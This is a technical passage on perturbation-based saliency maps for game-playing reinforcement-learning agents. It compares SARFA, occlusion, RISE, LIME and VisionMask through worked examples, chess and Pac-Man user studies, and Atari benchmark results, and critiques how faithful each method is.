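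3. **Measure how much the other actions changed relative to each other.** A second softmax leaves out the chosen action. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence compares the resulting shares before and after masking. It is 0 if they are identical and grows as they move apart. SARFA converts it into K = 1 / (1 + KL), which is 1 when the other actions keep their relative shares and approaches 0 as the divergence grows. Puri and colleagues call this relevance.
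4. **Combine the two with a harmonic mean,** S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp). The result is low if either number is low.

*Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* prints K in its appendix as the KL divergence itself, which reverses K's meaning. A region that affected only the chosen action would then have a K of 0 and a SARFA score of 0, when its score should be among the highest.

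### Three scores for the same frame

An invented game shows how the scores differ. A ship can move up, stay or move down. The frame contains a fuel gauge, a bonus item above the ship, and an enemy shot heading for the ship's current position. Hiding each of them in turn gives these Q-values:

| Frame | Up | Stay | Down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Fuel gauge hidden | 1 | 0 | −1 |
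| Bonus item hidden | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Enemy shot hidden | 3 | 4 | 1 |

The agent moves up. Hiding the gauge lowers all the Q-values by 2, and hiding the bonus item lowers only the Q-value for "up". Hiding the shot makes it look safe to stay. The agent has no policy logits, so the first score uses the Q-values in their place:

| Region | Greydanus and colleagues | Iyer and colleagues | SARFA |
|---|---|---|---|
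| Fuel gauge | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Bonus item | 2 | 2 | 0.62 |
| Enemy shot | 2 | 0 | 0.55 |

Greydanus and colleagues' score ranks the gauge highest, because hiding it changes three Q-values instead of one. Iyer and colleagues' score is the same for the gauge and the bonus item, because hiding either one lowers the Q-value for "up" by 2. Only SARFA gives the gauge a score of zero.

For the bonus item, the share of "up" falls from 0.665 to 0.212, so Δp is 0.453. The Q-values for "stay" and "down" don't change, so K is 1. The harmonic mean is 2 · 0.453 / 1.453 = 0.62.

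Hiding the shot leaves the Q-value for "up" at 3, but its share falls from 0.665 to 0.260 because the Q-value for "stay" has risen. Δp is therefore 0.406. Among the other two actions, the share of "stay" rises from 0.73 to 0.95. This gives a KL divergence of 0.17, a K of 0.85 and a final score of 0.55.

Puri and colleagues designed K to lower such scores. In their chess position, removing a black pawn on c6 improves another bishop move, Bb4, without changing the rating of the move that Stockfish plays. They conclude the pawn isn't relevant. By the same reasoning, the enemy shot should score close to zero, but K lowers its score only from 0.58 to 0.55.

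The penalty is much stronger when a very unattractive action becomes attractive. If an action's share among the alternatives rises from 1% to 90%, K falls to about 0.2. With only two actions, the only alternative always has a share of 1, so K is always 1 and has no effect.

It isn't clear that the shot should score low anyway. The shot has no effect on how good "up" is, but it is a strong reason to move up instead of staying. Both are reasonable readings of why the ship moved up. The score of Iyer and colleagues fits the first reading, and Δp alone fits the second. SARFA falls in between, at a point that depends on how the alternatives change relative to each other.

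SARFA also depends on the scale of the rewards. If the game counted points in units ten times as large, all the Q-values would be a tenth of their size. The agent would play the same way, but the bonus item's score would fall from 0.62 to 0.09. The other two scores would each shrink by the same factor in every region, so their maps would look the same after rescaling. A SARFA map might still look different, because the softmax isn't linear.

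The formula also needs a special rule for regions that count against the chosen action. Hiding such a region raises the action's share, so Δp is negative and the denominator can be zero, as it is when Δp is −0.3 and K is 0.3. Puri and colleagues state that scores lie between 0 and 1, so a program could give these regions a score of 0, although this loses the information that they worked against the action.

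### What SARFA cannot find by removing one piece

Puri and colleagues point out that their method can't show the importance of an empty square, because it only removes pieces, yet an open file can be the reason for a rook move. They suggest adding pieces to test this. Some removals also create impossible states, such as a chess position without a king (which they exclude) or a game of Pong without a paddle.

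The moving piece needs its own rule too. Without it, the chosen move is illegal and has no Q-value to compare.

They also acknowledge that testing each piece separately ignores dependencies between pieces. If two knights protect a bishop, both knights may get low saliency scores, as with the dog's two paws. Changing the score function won't fix this.

### Random masking with an agent's outputs

The score function and the masking scheme are separate choices. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps* tries several combinations. It pairs the blur of Greydanus and colleagues with the chosen action's Q-value, and it runs SARFA with both blurred and black circles. Random masking is another option, since RISE works with any single number the model produces.

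To explain an action a, first record which action the agent chooses in the complete state, then keep a fixed for all the masks. Let s_M be the state after mask M has hidden part of it. The RISE score of cell i for the Q-value is:

S_Q(i) = E[ Q(s_M, a) | M(i) = 1 ]

This is the average return the agent expects from action a when cell i is visible and the others are visible at random. If a could change with the mask, the map would mix the values of different actions.

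A Q-value is the sum of the state value and the advantage. An average of sums equals the sum of the averages, so:

S_Q(i) = S_V(i) + S_A(i)

The same is true of D, the average output when a cell is visible minus the average when it is hidden. A Q-value map is therefore the cell-by-cell sum of a state-value map and an advantage map. If the program uses the same masks for all three, the sum is exact even for a small sample, and the extra maps require no extra queries.

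The ship's fuel gauge and bonus item make a small example. Suppose that their effects add up and that the shot is always visible. The agent always takes the action with the highest Q-value, so the state value is the highest of the three Q-values:

| Visible | Q-value of "up" | State value | Advantage of "up" | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gauge and item | 3 | 3 | 0 | Up |
| Gauge only | 1 | 2 | −1 | Stay |
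| Item only | 1 | 1 | 0 | Up |
| Neither | −1 | 0 | −1 | Stay |

With p = 0.5, all four masks are equally likely. D for each output is:

| Output | Fuel gauge | Bonus item |
|---|---|---|
| Q-value of "up" | 2 | 2 |
| State value | 2 | 1 |
| Advantage of "up" | 0 | 1 |
| Agent chooses "up" (1) or not (0) | 0 | 1 |

Both regions score 2 in the Q-value map. The gauge's score comes entirely from its effect on the state value, while the bonus item's score comes half from its effect on the state value and half from its effect on the choice of action.

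*Dueling Network Architectures* notes that if an agent always chooses the best action, the chosen action's advantage is exactly 0. Masking can change this advantage only by making another action better, which makes it negative. Under systematic occlusion, a region therefore scores 0 unless hiding it changes the agent's choice. If hiding a region cut the lead of "up" over the next-best action from 1 to 0.1, the region would still look irrelevant.

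Comparing the chosen action with the average of all the actions avoids this. The dueling network also subtracts the average, because doing so made training more stable. In the ship example, the Q-value of "up" is 1 above the average in the complete frame and 0.33 below it with the bonus item hidden, a drop of 1.33. Smaller drops would register too. The difference from the average is not the advantage as defined earlier, so the map's label should include which version it shows.

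### Explaining an agent that reveals only its action

The last row of the table uses only the agent's action, not its Q-values. A cell's RISE score is then the share of masks keeping that cell for which the agent still chooses "up". This is 100% for the bonus item and 50% for the gauge, the same as the overall average.

Random masking is useful when an outsider can see only which action an agent takes. Hiding one region at a time then shows only whether the action changes, while random masking gives the percentage of trials in which the agent takes the same action when a given cell is kept. With 1,000 masks at p = 0.5, about 500 keep each cell, so the standard deviation of its percentage is at most about 2.2 points.

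If the agent reports action probabilities, averaging these is less noisy than averaging the choice alone, because they contain more information. If it reports only Q-values, a softmax can turn them into shares, as SARFA does. The Atari benchmark treated this softmax as a setting to tune for both RISE and occlusion. With the softmax, the map shows how strongly the agent prefers the action to the others, rather than how well it expects to do with that action.

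As expected, none of the SARFA maps among the benchmark's examples marked the on-screen score, while maps from all the other methods regularly did. The score indicates how well the game is going but is little help in deciding which way to move.

Random masking can also use the scores that compare a masked state with the original. The program scores each mask, then subtracts the average score for masks that keep a region from the average for masks that hide it. But because the score is half the squared change in the logits, the score for hiding two regions may not equal the sum of their separate scores. Suppose two regions each raise the same logit by 2. Hiding one gives a score of 2 and hiding both gives 8, so hiding the second adds 6. Random masking at p = 0.5 gives each region the average of 2 and 6, which is 4, while occlusion gives it 2. The two methods disagree even though the regions'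 effects on the logit are additive, so a gap between them no longer shows that the regions interact inside the agent.

In board games, random masking also has to keep the chosen move legal, so every mask must keep the moving piece and both kings. Removing half of the other pieces may leave a position unrelated to the original tactic. With a high keep probability, such as 0.9, some masks would remove both protecting knights but leave most of the position in place.

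### Continuous actions

Robots and simulated bodies often have continuous actions, such as the force to apply at each joint. Such an agent has no list of separate actions, so it has no set of Q-values to put through a softmax, and SARFA's comparison with "the other actions" doesn't apply.

The output can then be the action itself, but a change in it is hard to interpret without a reference point. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* used 0 as the reference for simulated muscles, where an output of 0 keeps the activation constant, a positive output raises it and a negative output lowers it. The paper used a white-box method, but masking needs a reference for the same reason.

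Suppose hiding the target changes one muscle's output from 0.6 to 0.1 and another's from −0.6 to −0.1. The ordinary drop is 0.5 for the first muscle and −0.5 for the second, although both movements weakened equally. Measuring each output's distance from 0 gives a drop of 0.5 for both. That measure would be wrong for a steering wheel in the middle of a bend, where 0 means driving straight ahead and the natural reference may be the current angle.

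The method of Greydanus and colleagues uses squared changes, which need no reference and can combine several outputs. However, they lose the direction of the change. They also add quantities with different units, so an output with a large numerical range can dominate the map. Some continuous-control agents have a component that estimates the Q-value of any action it receives. For these agents, the program can hold the chosen action fixed and use the Q-value drop or RISE as before.

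### Do the maps help people solve chess puzzles?

Puri and colleagues tested the three scores on forty chess players with ratings between 1600 and 2000. Each player received fifteen puzzles, either without a map or with a map from one of the methods:

| Map shown | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.67% | 77.53 seconds |
| SARFA | 72.41% | 67.02 seconds |
| Greydanus and colleagues | 40.84% | 70.95 seconds |
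| Iyer and colleagues | 24.60% | 102.26 seconds |

SARFA's maps helped players, and the other two kinds made them do worse. In Puri and colleagues' own table, players with the maps of Iyer and colleagues solved fewer than half as many puzzles as players without a map, and took longer. This contradicts the paper's claim that those maps are "marginally better" than no map because they highlight few pieces.

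The paper gives no margins of error. If the 600 answers were divided equally among the four conditions, each percentage would have a standard error of up to about 4 points. SARFA's lead of almost 16 points over showing no map would then be hard to explain by chance, although answers from the same player or about the same puzzle aren't independent.

The study measures how useful the maps are as hints. In a puzzle with one correct move, a map that marks the pieces involved in that move reveals part of the solution. A map that also marks White's queen because the whole position depends on it may accurately describe Stockfish's ratings, but it misleads the player.

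In a second test, three stronger players, all rated above 2200, marked the important pieces in 100 puzzles, and Puri and colleagues compared the maps with the majority's choices. SARFA agreed best with the experts, with a 92% chance of scoring a randomly chosen important piece above a randomly chosen unimportant one. Its harmonic mean of Δp and K also did better than either alone, or than their average, geometric mean or minimum. The agreement with human players is strong, but as in the first test, Stockfish may not rely on the same pieces.

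Iyer and colleagues tested their object saliency maps by asking forty people to predict Pac-Man's next move. Half saw screenshots, and half saw only the maps, which did not show the walls or the identities of the objects. The screenshot group was right 56.5% of the time and the map group 58.0%, which is not a significant difference.

The groups did differ on individual puzzles. In one, 75% of participants given screenshots expected Pac-Man to turn left toward a cherry, while 60% of those given maps correctly predicted that it would continue down toward a row of pellets. The maps were most useful where the agent's choices differed from what a person would expect, but the study included too few such cases to show how often this happens.

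## Which maps are most faithful for game-playing agents?

The chess and Pac-Man studies tested whether maps help people, but a map can help without accurately showing what the agent's output depends on. In *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, Huber, Limmer and André (2022) tested faithfulness directly by changing the frames and recording how the agent responded. Their benchmark includes both occlusion and RISE.

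### Five methods on four Atari games

Huber and colleagues trained a deep Q-network on each of four games. They chose Breakout and Space Invaders because this type of agent plays them very well, and Frostbite and Ms. Pac-Man because it plays them badly. Each agent receives the last four frames, reduced to 84 by 84 grayscale pixels.

They compared occlusion, RISE, SARFA, the blur method of Greydanus and colleagues (which they call Noise Sensitivity), and LIME, which they ran with three ways of dividing a frame into superpixels. They tried 4,918 combinations of settings on ten varied game states and, for each method, kept the best combination that took at most three seconds per map. The chosen settings were a black patch two pixels wide for occlusion, a black circle with a radius of two pixels for SARFA, and 1,000 masks on an 8-by-8 grid with p = 0.5 for RISE.

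The final comparison used 1,000 states from each game and only the insertion test. Huber and colleagues left out deletion because they considered it too similar to the way masking methods make their maps. Their test starts from a fully replaced frame and restores 84 pixels at a time (about 1.2% of the frame). They ran four versions, which combine two outputs with two replacement values:

- The output is either the Q-value of the chosen action or its advantage, which they estimate as that Q-value minus the average over all actions.
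- The replacement is either black, which is close to the background color of most Atari games, or noise, meaning a random brightness for each pixel.

Pac-Man's Q-values ranged from about 1 to about 50, so a few states could have dominated the average. Huber and colleagues therefore divided each Q-value by the Q-value of the complete frame. They also tried rescaling every curve to run from 0 to 1, but this made the scores vary far more between states. They suspect this happened because the agents sometimes gave a fully replaced frame a higher Q-value than the complete frame, which turns the rescaled curve upside down.

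### Occlusion and RISE swap places

These are the average scores for the Q-value, where higher is better. The last column is a control that ranks the pixels at random. Huber and colleagues added gray occlusion after seeing how badly black occlusion did with noise:

| Game | Replacement in the test | Occlusion, black | Occlusion, gray | RISE | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man | Black | 3.08 | 0.32 | 1.01 | 0.53 |
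| Pac-Man | Noise | 0.54 | 2.98 | 1.10 | 0.85 |
| Frostbite | Black | 5.65 | 0.50 | 2.40 | 0.51 |
| Frostbite | Noise | 0.56 | 3.54 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Space Invaders | Black | 1.01 | 0.48 | 0.89 | 0.56 |
| Space Invaders | Noise | −0.70 | 0.07 | −0.39 | −1.10 |
| Breakout | Black | 3.16 | 1.99 | 3.39 | 2.13 |
| Breakout | Noise | −0.72 | −0.83 | −0.97 | −2.21 |

On the test with black replacement, black occlusion scored about three times as high as RISE on Pac-Man and more than twice as high on Frostbite. On the test with noise replacement, RISE scored higher than black occlusion on both games, but it did only slightly better than a random ranking, and black occlusion did worse than one. Gray occlusion scored far higher than both on the noise test but about the same as a random ranking on the black test.

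A frame with two pixels shows how this can happen. One pixel is a white pellet with brightness 1, and the other is an empty black corridor with brightness 0. A bright spot in the corridor would look like a ghost, so the Q-value is the pellet's brightness minus twice the corridor's. The complete frame has a Q-value of 1.

Black occlusion gives the pellet a score of 1 and the corridor a score of 0, because painting a black corridor black changes nothing. Gray occlusion, with a brightness of 0.5, gives the pellet 0.5 and the corridor 1. Noise also has an average brightness of 0.5, so the two insertion tests give these average scores:

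| Map | Pixel restored first | Black test | Noise test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black occlusion | Pellet | 0.75 | 0.125 |
| Gray occlusion | Corridor | 0.25 | 0.375 |

Both maps are correct. The black map shows which objects the agent's estimate depends on, while the gray map also shows where an extra object would change it. In the noise test, removing false ghosts from the corridor matters more than restoring the pellet.

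RISE also replaces hidden parts with black, so this example doesn't explain why it coped better with noise than black occlusion did. One possible reason is that its cells are about ten pixels wide. A map this coarse restores an object together with the empty space around it, whereas a map with two-pixel patches can restore small fragments and leave noise on every side.

### What a score of 5.65 means

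The score would be 1 if the Q-value stayed at its complete-frame level throughout the test. A score of 5.65 on Frostbite means that the agent's Q-values for the partly restored frames were, on average, more than five times as high as for the complete frames.

This is partly because of how occlusion ranks objects. Hiding a ghost raises Pac-Man's Q-value, so the ghost gets a negative score and the test restores it last. Until then, the agent sees pellets and no ghosts. A map that ranked the ghost first because the agent's estimate depends heavily on it would score badly. The insertion score therefore measures how well a map identifies evidence for a high Q-value, and penalizes maps that highlight threats. This puts the blur method of Greydanus and colleagues at a disadvantage, because its squared score gives threats and opportunities the same sign.

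The division can also inflate the scores. When the complete frame has a very low Q-value, a modest rise becomes a large ratio, which may be one reason the results vary so much between states. On Pac-Man with black replacement, occlusion averaged 3.08 with a standard deviation of 3.2, and RISE averaged 1.01 with a standard deviation of 1.8. With this much spread, RISE may well score higher than occlusion in many individual states.

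The averages are more certain than they appear from these numbers. If the 1,000 states were independent, the difference of 2.07 between occlusion and RISE would have a standard error of about 0.12. The states come from a continuous stream of play, so neighboring ones are similar and the true uncertainty is larger. But even if they were equivalent to only 50 independent states, the standard error would be about 0.5, and the difference would still be four times as large. However, RISE's lead of 0.04 over a random ranking on Frostbite is smaller than its standard error even if all the states are independent.

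Breakout doesn't follow the pattern of the other games. RISE scored slightly higher than occlusion under black replacement and slightly lower under noise, and gray occlusion didn't help. LIME had the highest score in three of the four tests, including 7.48 for the Q-value with black replacement, where its standard deviation was 9.6. Huber and colleagues note that Breakout had the most variable results of the four games, but they don't explain why it differs. The ten states used for tuning may have contributed, since they seem to have come from Pac-Man.

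### SARFA leads when the test measures the advantage

For the advantage, SARFA did best with black replacement in three games. In Breakout it came second to LIME, which scored 0.71. Huber and colleagues also tested SARFA with blurred circles:

| Game | Replacement in the test | SARFA, black | SARFA, blur | Occlusion, black | Occlusion, gray | RISE | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
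| Pac-Man | Black | 1.70 | 0.23 | 1.23 | −0.13 | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| Pac-Man | Noise | −0.74 | 1.12 | −0.52 | 0.44 | −0.01 | −0.22 |
| Frostbite | Black | 1.22 | 0.30 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Frostbite | Noise | 0.20 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.66 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Space Invaders | Black | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| Space Invaders | Noise | 0.79 | 1.02 | 0.76 | 1.04 | 0.66 | 0.89 |
| Breakout | Black | 0.53 | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.07 |
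| Breakout | Noise | −0.92 | −0.40 | −0.42 | 0.40 | 0.85 | −0.76 |

SARFA's lead with black replacement makes sense because its score, like the advantage, compares the chosen action with the alternatives. Occlusion and RISE explained the Q-value in this benchmark, but either could explain the advantage instead. Huber and colleagues didn't test this, so the table shows how occlusion and RISE perform with a less suitable output, not the best they could do.

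SARFA depends on the replacement value as much as occlusion does. With black circles, it scored worse than a random ranking on the noise test in every game. With blurred circles, it had the highest scores on that test for Pac-Man and Frostbite. The blurred version did much worse on the black test in every game, which is surprising because a blur is supposed to avoid dependence on a particular color.

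The noise results for Space Invaders and Breakout are too variable to support a ranking. In Space Invaders, the scores range from 0.66 to 1.04, with standard deviations of about 3 to 4. In Breakout, RISE has the highest score, 0.85, but its standard deviation is 6.1.

### Is RISE the best choice for all the tests?

Huber and colleagues conclude that no method did well on every test. They say RISE comes closest to suiting them all, but is considerably weaker than occlusion or SARFA when those methods use settings that match the test.

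RISE looks less strong when the results are counted. Each method had 16 tests, four for each game. In the original comparison, RISE beat the random ranking in 14 tests, more than any other method. Black occlusion beat it in 10 and black SARFA in 8. But SARFA with blurred circles, which Huber and colleagues added later, beat the random ranking in all 16. RISE scored higher than blurred SARFA in eight tests and lower in the other eight.

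RISE loses to a well-matched method in 14 of the 16 tests, where the matched method is occlusion for the Q-value tests and SARFA for the advantage tests, each using the better-suited of its two replacement values. Both of RISE's wins are in Breakout.

RISE's strength is that it rarely fails completely, but its average score on Pac-Man is lower than occlusion's. The average of the two Q-value tests is 1.81 for black occlusion, 1.65 for gray occlusion and 1.06 for RISE. Someone who couldn't choose between the black and noise tests would therefore still get a higher expected score from either version of occlusion.

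The comparison with a matched method is also uneven because occlusion and SARFA were each tested with a second replacement value and RISE wasn't. On the Pac-Man noise test, gray occlusion scored 2.98 and RISE scored 1.10, but the occlusion map was made for that test, while the RISE map was made for the black one. RISE can also fill hidden cells with gray or noise, which might raise its score just as sharply.

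The tests that replace pixels with black are fairer in this respect, because occlusion and RISE both used black to make their maps. Occlusion still did best on the Q-value test in three of the four games, so its lead there can't be due to the replacement value.

### The time limit and the tuning

Resolution is a more likely explanation. An 8-by-8 grid divides the frame into cells of about 110 pixels each, so RISE's first restoration step of 84 pixels covers less than one cell, but it could restore 21 separate occlusion patches. This gives occlusion a large advantage in a game where a pellet or a ball is only a few pixels across. The final comparison includes no occlusion map as coarse as RISE's.

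RISE could have used a finer grid, but with only 1,000 masks the map would have been much noisier. About 1,900 queries fit in the three-second limit, which is enough for occlusion to cover the frame with two-pixel patches, but RISE would need far more for a dependable map at that resolution. The limit is therefore suitable for comparing what the methods can do quickly, but the results can't show which would be more faithful with unlimited time.

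Without the limit, occlusion and SARFA might have gained more than RISE. The best settings in the tuning experiments used patches or circles of one pixel and took 11 to 12 seconds:

| Method | Best tuning score | Score of the setting used | Rank of the setting used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 6.76 | 2.33 | 5th of 40 |
| SARFA | 7.03 | 1.46 | 2nd of 20 |
| RISE | 3.21 | 2.66 | 14th of 2,268 |

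The ranks are based on the assumption that Huber and colleagues ran every combination in the ranges they list. Scores in different rows aren't comparable, because each method appears to have its own scale. For example, the scores of the ten settings for the blur method add up to zero. Within each row, though, the time limit reduced the scores of occlusion and SARFA by a large fraction and RISE's score only a little.

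RISE's tuning has a different weakness. It compared over 2,000 combinations of settings on only ten states, so the winning combination probably won partly by chance. That combination used 1,000 masks, even though 1,500 would have reduced the noise and still taken only about 2.4 seconds. Random variation can easily produce such a result, and the result suggests that the tuning couldn't distinguish RISE's better settings from one another.

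The tuning also combined all four tests into one number. A setting that did extremely well with black and badly with noise could therefore beat one that did moderately well with both, which helps explain how black occlusion and black SARFA won despite their poor noise results. Huber and colleagues ran the additional tests with gray and blur because the tuning had shown them that the color mattered. They advise researchers to decide what they want to know and then tune the method for that question. Adjusting the settings until the maps look reasonable can produce convincing maps that don't match the agent.

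### Randomizing the agent's network

Huber and colleagues also ran the parameter-randomization test on 1,000 states from each game. They randomized one layer at a time, starting with the output layer, and measured how similar each new map was to the original. Occlusion, RISE and SARFA all passed. Their maps changed about as much as those of the best gradient methods in earlier studies.

The blur method of Greydanus and colleagues did worse. Its maps changed little after the output layer lost its learned weights, even though this layer determines which action the agent prefers. Huber and colleagues tried two changes to find out why. Replacing the blur with black circles made almost no difference. Scoring only the chosen action, instead of summing the squared changes across all actions, made the maps depend much more on the output layer.

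They attribute the problem to the original formula, which measures a general disturbance across the outputs. A short calculation supports this. If blurring a patch changes the last hidden layer by a list of numbers h, and the output layer has independent random weights with mean zero, then the expected sum of squared changes over all the actions is proportional to the sum of the squares of h. With random output weights, the map therefore mostly shows how strongly each patch disturbs the hidden layer, which still has its learned weights. If the trained output layer also passes on most of this disturbance, the two maps will look alike.

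The insertion tests include only the original formula, so they don't directly show how much the correction helps. But blurred SARFA uses the same kind of blur, with slightly smaller circles, and a score that focuses on the chosen action. It did better than the method of Greydanus and colleagues in all eight advantage tests.

LIME's maps also looked similar before and after randomization on one of the three similarity measures, which compares the edges in two maps. LIME divides a frame into the same superpixels every time, so the edges stay in the same places whatever the network has learned. The other two measures did not show this similarity.

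### Damaging the frames while the agent plays

An insertion test covers one moment at a time, but a small change in an agent's choice can affect everything that follows. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025) describes a common alternative, which is to remove the features an explanation marks as critical and measure how much the agent's performance falls.

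Helmboldt (2022) used this approach in a master's thesis, *Evaluating Saliency Map Methods in Reinforcement Learning*. At every step of a game of Breakout, the program made a saliency map from the intact frames, deleted the most salient pixels and let the agent act on what was left. Helmboldt recorded the percentage of pixels that had to go before the agent's score first fell below 5% of its normal level. He tested a weak agent, which normally scored 38, and a strong one, which scored 380:

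| Method | Access | Weak agent | Strong agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | White-box | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| Plain gradients | White-box | 1.4% | 1.5% |
| RISE | Black-box | 1.2% | 1.4% |
| LIME, Quickshift superpixels | Black-box | Not within 10% | 1.4% |
| LIME, Felzenszwalb superpixels | Black-box | 2.0% | 4.6% |

RISE was the best black-box method for the weak agent and tied with one version of LIME for the strong one. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces the output back through the network, did much better than either method. Helmboldt didn't include occlusion.

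The percentages are less precise than they look because the agent played only one game at each level of deletion, and the results fluctuated. With RISE, the strong agent's score first fell below the threshold at 1.4%, then rose slightly above it and stayed there until 4.6%. RISE would look much worse if the measure were when the score fell below the threshold permanently.

The test also favors a different kind of map. With RISE's map, the test deleted a patch of bricks and left the ball and paddle alone, while with the map from layer-wise relevance propagation, it deleted the ball. Removing bricks from every frame may put the agent in a situation it never met in training, which could make its play collapse. Deleting other patches of bricks of the same size would help show whether the patch RISE identified mattered more than the others.

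### VisionMask trains a network to draw the masks

Zuo, Khan and colleagues introduced VisionMask in *Why the Agent Made that Decision* (IJCAI 2025). They train a second network to draw the mask in one pass, instead of running the agent on many masked frames for every map. This network produces a separate mask for each possible action.

Training uses roughly 8,000 to 16,000 recorded states from each game. The program applies the masks, fills the hidden parts with a replacement value, runs the agent on the result and adjusts the mask network toward four goals:

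1. The agent still chooses its original action when it sees only what that action's mask shows.
2. Its preference for that action is weaker when it sees what the other actions' masks show.
3. When the program inverts a mask and shows only the parts it had hidden, the agent has no preference among the actions.
4. The masks stay small, so the network can't succeed by showing the whole frame.

VisionMask doesn't change the agent, but training its mask network requires sending gradients back through the agent, so the network can't be trained with only black-box access. Once it is trained, making a map requires no gradients.

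Zuo and colleagues compared VisionMask with five other methods on three Atari games, Super Mario Bros., the shooter VizDoom and a driving simulator. Each cell in this table gives the insertion score first and the deletion score second, in percent. A high insertion score and a low deletion score are good:

| Environment | LIME | RISE | Greydanus and colleagues | SARFA | VisionMask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
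| Super Mario Bros. | 30.2 / 27.0 | 38.0 / 18.9 | 20.2 / 56.4 | 21.4 / 55.6 | 67.6 / 20.4 |
| Enduro | 38.0 / 36.3 | 39.1 / 37.6 | 33.3 / 34.6 | 33.4 / 33.3 | 41.2 / 32.9 |
| Seaquest | 21.4 / 14.3 | 29.0 / 8.1 | 7.9 / 14.4 | 8.7 / 7.6 | 34.3 / 6.4 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 37.7 / 32.7 | 45.7 / 26.2 | 14.2 / 39.1 | 15.6 / 18.8 | 62.8 / 17.0 |
| VizDoom | 11.2 / 35.1 | 14.5 / 14.6 | 17.2 / 20.7 | 17.4 / 16.7 | 18.1 / 14.2 |
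| Driving simulator | 23.6 / 20.0 | 22.1 / 20.0 | 24.7 / 20.9 | 25.6 / 20.4 | 25.8 / 19.8 |

VisionMask had the best insertion score in all six environments and the best deletion score in all but Super Mario Bros., where RISE was slightly ahead. The fifth method, an earlier mask-drawing network called Explainer, had the second-best insertion score in four environments but the worst in Enduro. VisionMask's leads in Super Mario Bros. and Ms. Pac-Man are large. In the driving simulator, VisionMask and SARFA differ by less than one point on both tests, and the table gives no margins of error.

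VisionMask had an advantage in these tests. Its training rewards masks that preserve the agent's choice, and the preprint describes insertion and deletion tests that use the same replacement value as the training. For most environments, this was a background color or image chosen to suit the game. The overlap between training and testing is clearest in a third measure, which applies the whole map as a mask and counts how often the agent still makes the same choice. VisionMask scored between 88% and 99.6% on this measure, but its first training goal was to optimize almost exactly the same thing.

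That measure is also hard to interpret for the other methods, because it depends on the scale of a map as well as its ranking. A map with a value of 0.9 everywhere would contain no information, but the agent would see a slightly faded version of the whole frame and would probably act as before.

### Did RISE fail in the VisionMask tests?

Zuo and colleagues argue that RISE's maps contain little information because they spread importance scores almost evenly over the frame. On a measure of sparseness that runs from 0% for a uniform map toward 100% for a concentrated one, RISE scored 2% or less in every environment.

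But RISE's formula tends to produce even-looking maps because its scores contain an offset. Subtracting the average output and setting negative scores to zero would make the map much sparser without changing the order of the most salient pixels. The insertion and deletion tests use only the order of the pixels, and RISE did reasonably well on them, with a higher insertion score than both SARFA and the method of Greydanus and colleagues in four of the six environments.

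RISE has excellent results on a robustness measure, which checks how much a map changes when the frame changes slightly. The offset may explain these results too, because a nearly uniform map can't change much.

RISE may even have been explaining the wrong output. Zuo and colleagues used Facebook's implementation of RISE, which uses a sigmoid to score each action independently of the others, but their tests measured the action's probability. Unless they changed this part of the code, RISE could have done better if it had explained that probability instead.

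The results for SARFA and the method of Greydanus and colleagues are stranger. In Super Mario Bros., their SRGs (the insertion score minus the deletion score) were −34 and −36, respectively. Maps that highlighted irrelevant objects should score close to zero, as a random order would. If the tests ran until every pixel had changed, reversing the two rankings would turn these scores into +34 and +36, well above RISE's +19. Both methods use the same blur, so it would be worth checking whether the program oriented or sorted their maps incorrectly.

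Zuo and colleagues give a more general reason to expect masking methods to do badly, which is that these methods test local features and ignore how features work in combination. This is true of SARFA and the method of Greydanus and colleagues, but not of RISE. The difference could explain some of RISE's lead over the other two on the insertion test, which reveals many pixels together.

### Two benchmarks disagree about Pac-Man

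Both benchmarks test RISE and SARFA on Ms. Pac-Man but rank the two methods in opposite orders. In Huber and colleagues' tests, SARFA had a much higher advantage score than RISE when its replacement value suited the test. In Zuo and colleagues' tests, RISE had an insertion score of 45.7%, compared with 15.6% for SARFA.

The two studies used different agents. Huber and colleagues used a deep Q-network that played the game badly and received grayscale frames, while Zuo and colleagues used color frames and an agent trained with PPO, an algorithm that learns action probabilities directly. SARFA's formula was designed for Q-values, so Zuo and colleagues had to apply it to a different output. The replacement values also differed. Zuo and colleagues filled the hidden parts of Ms. Pac-Man with a constant blue, as in VisionMask's training, whereas SARFA normally uses a blur. Huber and colleagues tuned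 every method for their tests, while Zuo and colleagues took the baselines from published code.

Any of these differences could have reversed the order, and neither study varied them one at a time. Zuo and colleagues also left out plain occlusion, so their results don't show whether its lead over RISE in the black Q-value tests extends to newer agents. Running both methods on one of their agents with the same grid, replacement value, output and number of queries would test this much better than comparing the published scores.

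## Do salient regions explain what an agent does?

Suppose a saliency map of a Breakout agent marks a gap in the brick wall. Such a gap is called a tunnel, and a ball that gets through it can bounce around above the bricks and score quickly. Someone looking at the map might draw any of these conclusions:

- Changing the pixels around the gap changes the agent's output in this frame.
- The agent recognizes tunnels and aims at them.
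- The agent would score less over a whole game if it couldn't see the gap.

Masking directly tests only the claim about the output. Insertion and deletion tests check the same kind of claim, so a perfect score on them doesn't establish the other two. The agent might respond to those pixels because of where they are on the screen, whether or not they form a tunnel. Or the gap might determine which of two equally good moves the agent chooses.

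### Hint pixels planted in the frame

Greydanus and colleagues tested their blur-based maps in a case where they knew what the agent relied on. They took a strong Atari agent as the expert and added "hint pixels" to the top of each frame to mark the expert's most likely action. Then they trained new agents to predict the expert's action from these frames. An agent could succeed by using the hint and ignoring the game. The control agents were given random hint pixels, so they had to learn from the game itself.

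All the agents scored at or above the human baseline, and the researchers couldn't tell the overfit agents from the others by watching them play. The saliency maps differed clearly in all three games, with the overfit agents responding strongly to the hint pixels. This is good evidence that masking can expose a shortcut that an agent's behavior doesn't reveal.

The test was also fairly easy because each frame contained only one copy of the hint. If the hint had appeared in two corners, a method that blurs one region at a time could have missed both copies.

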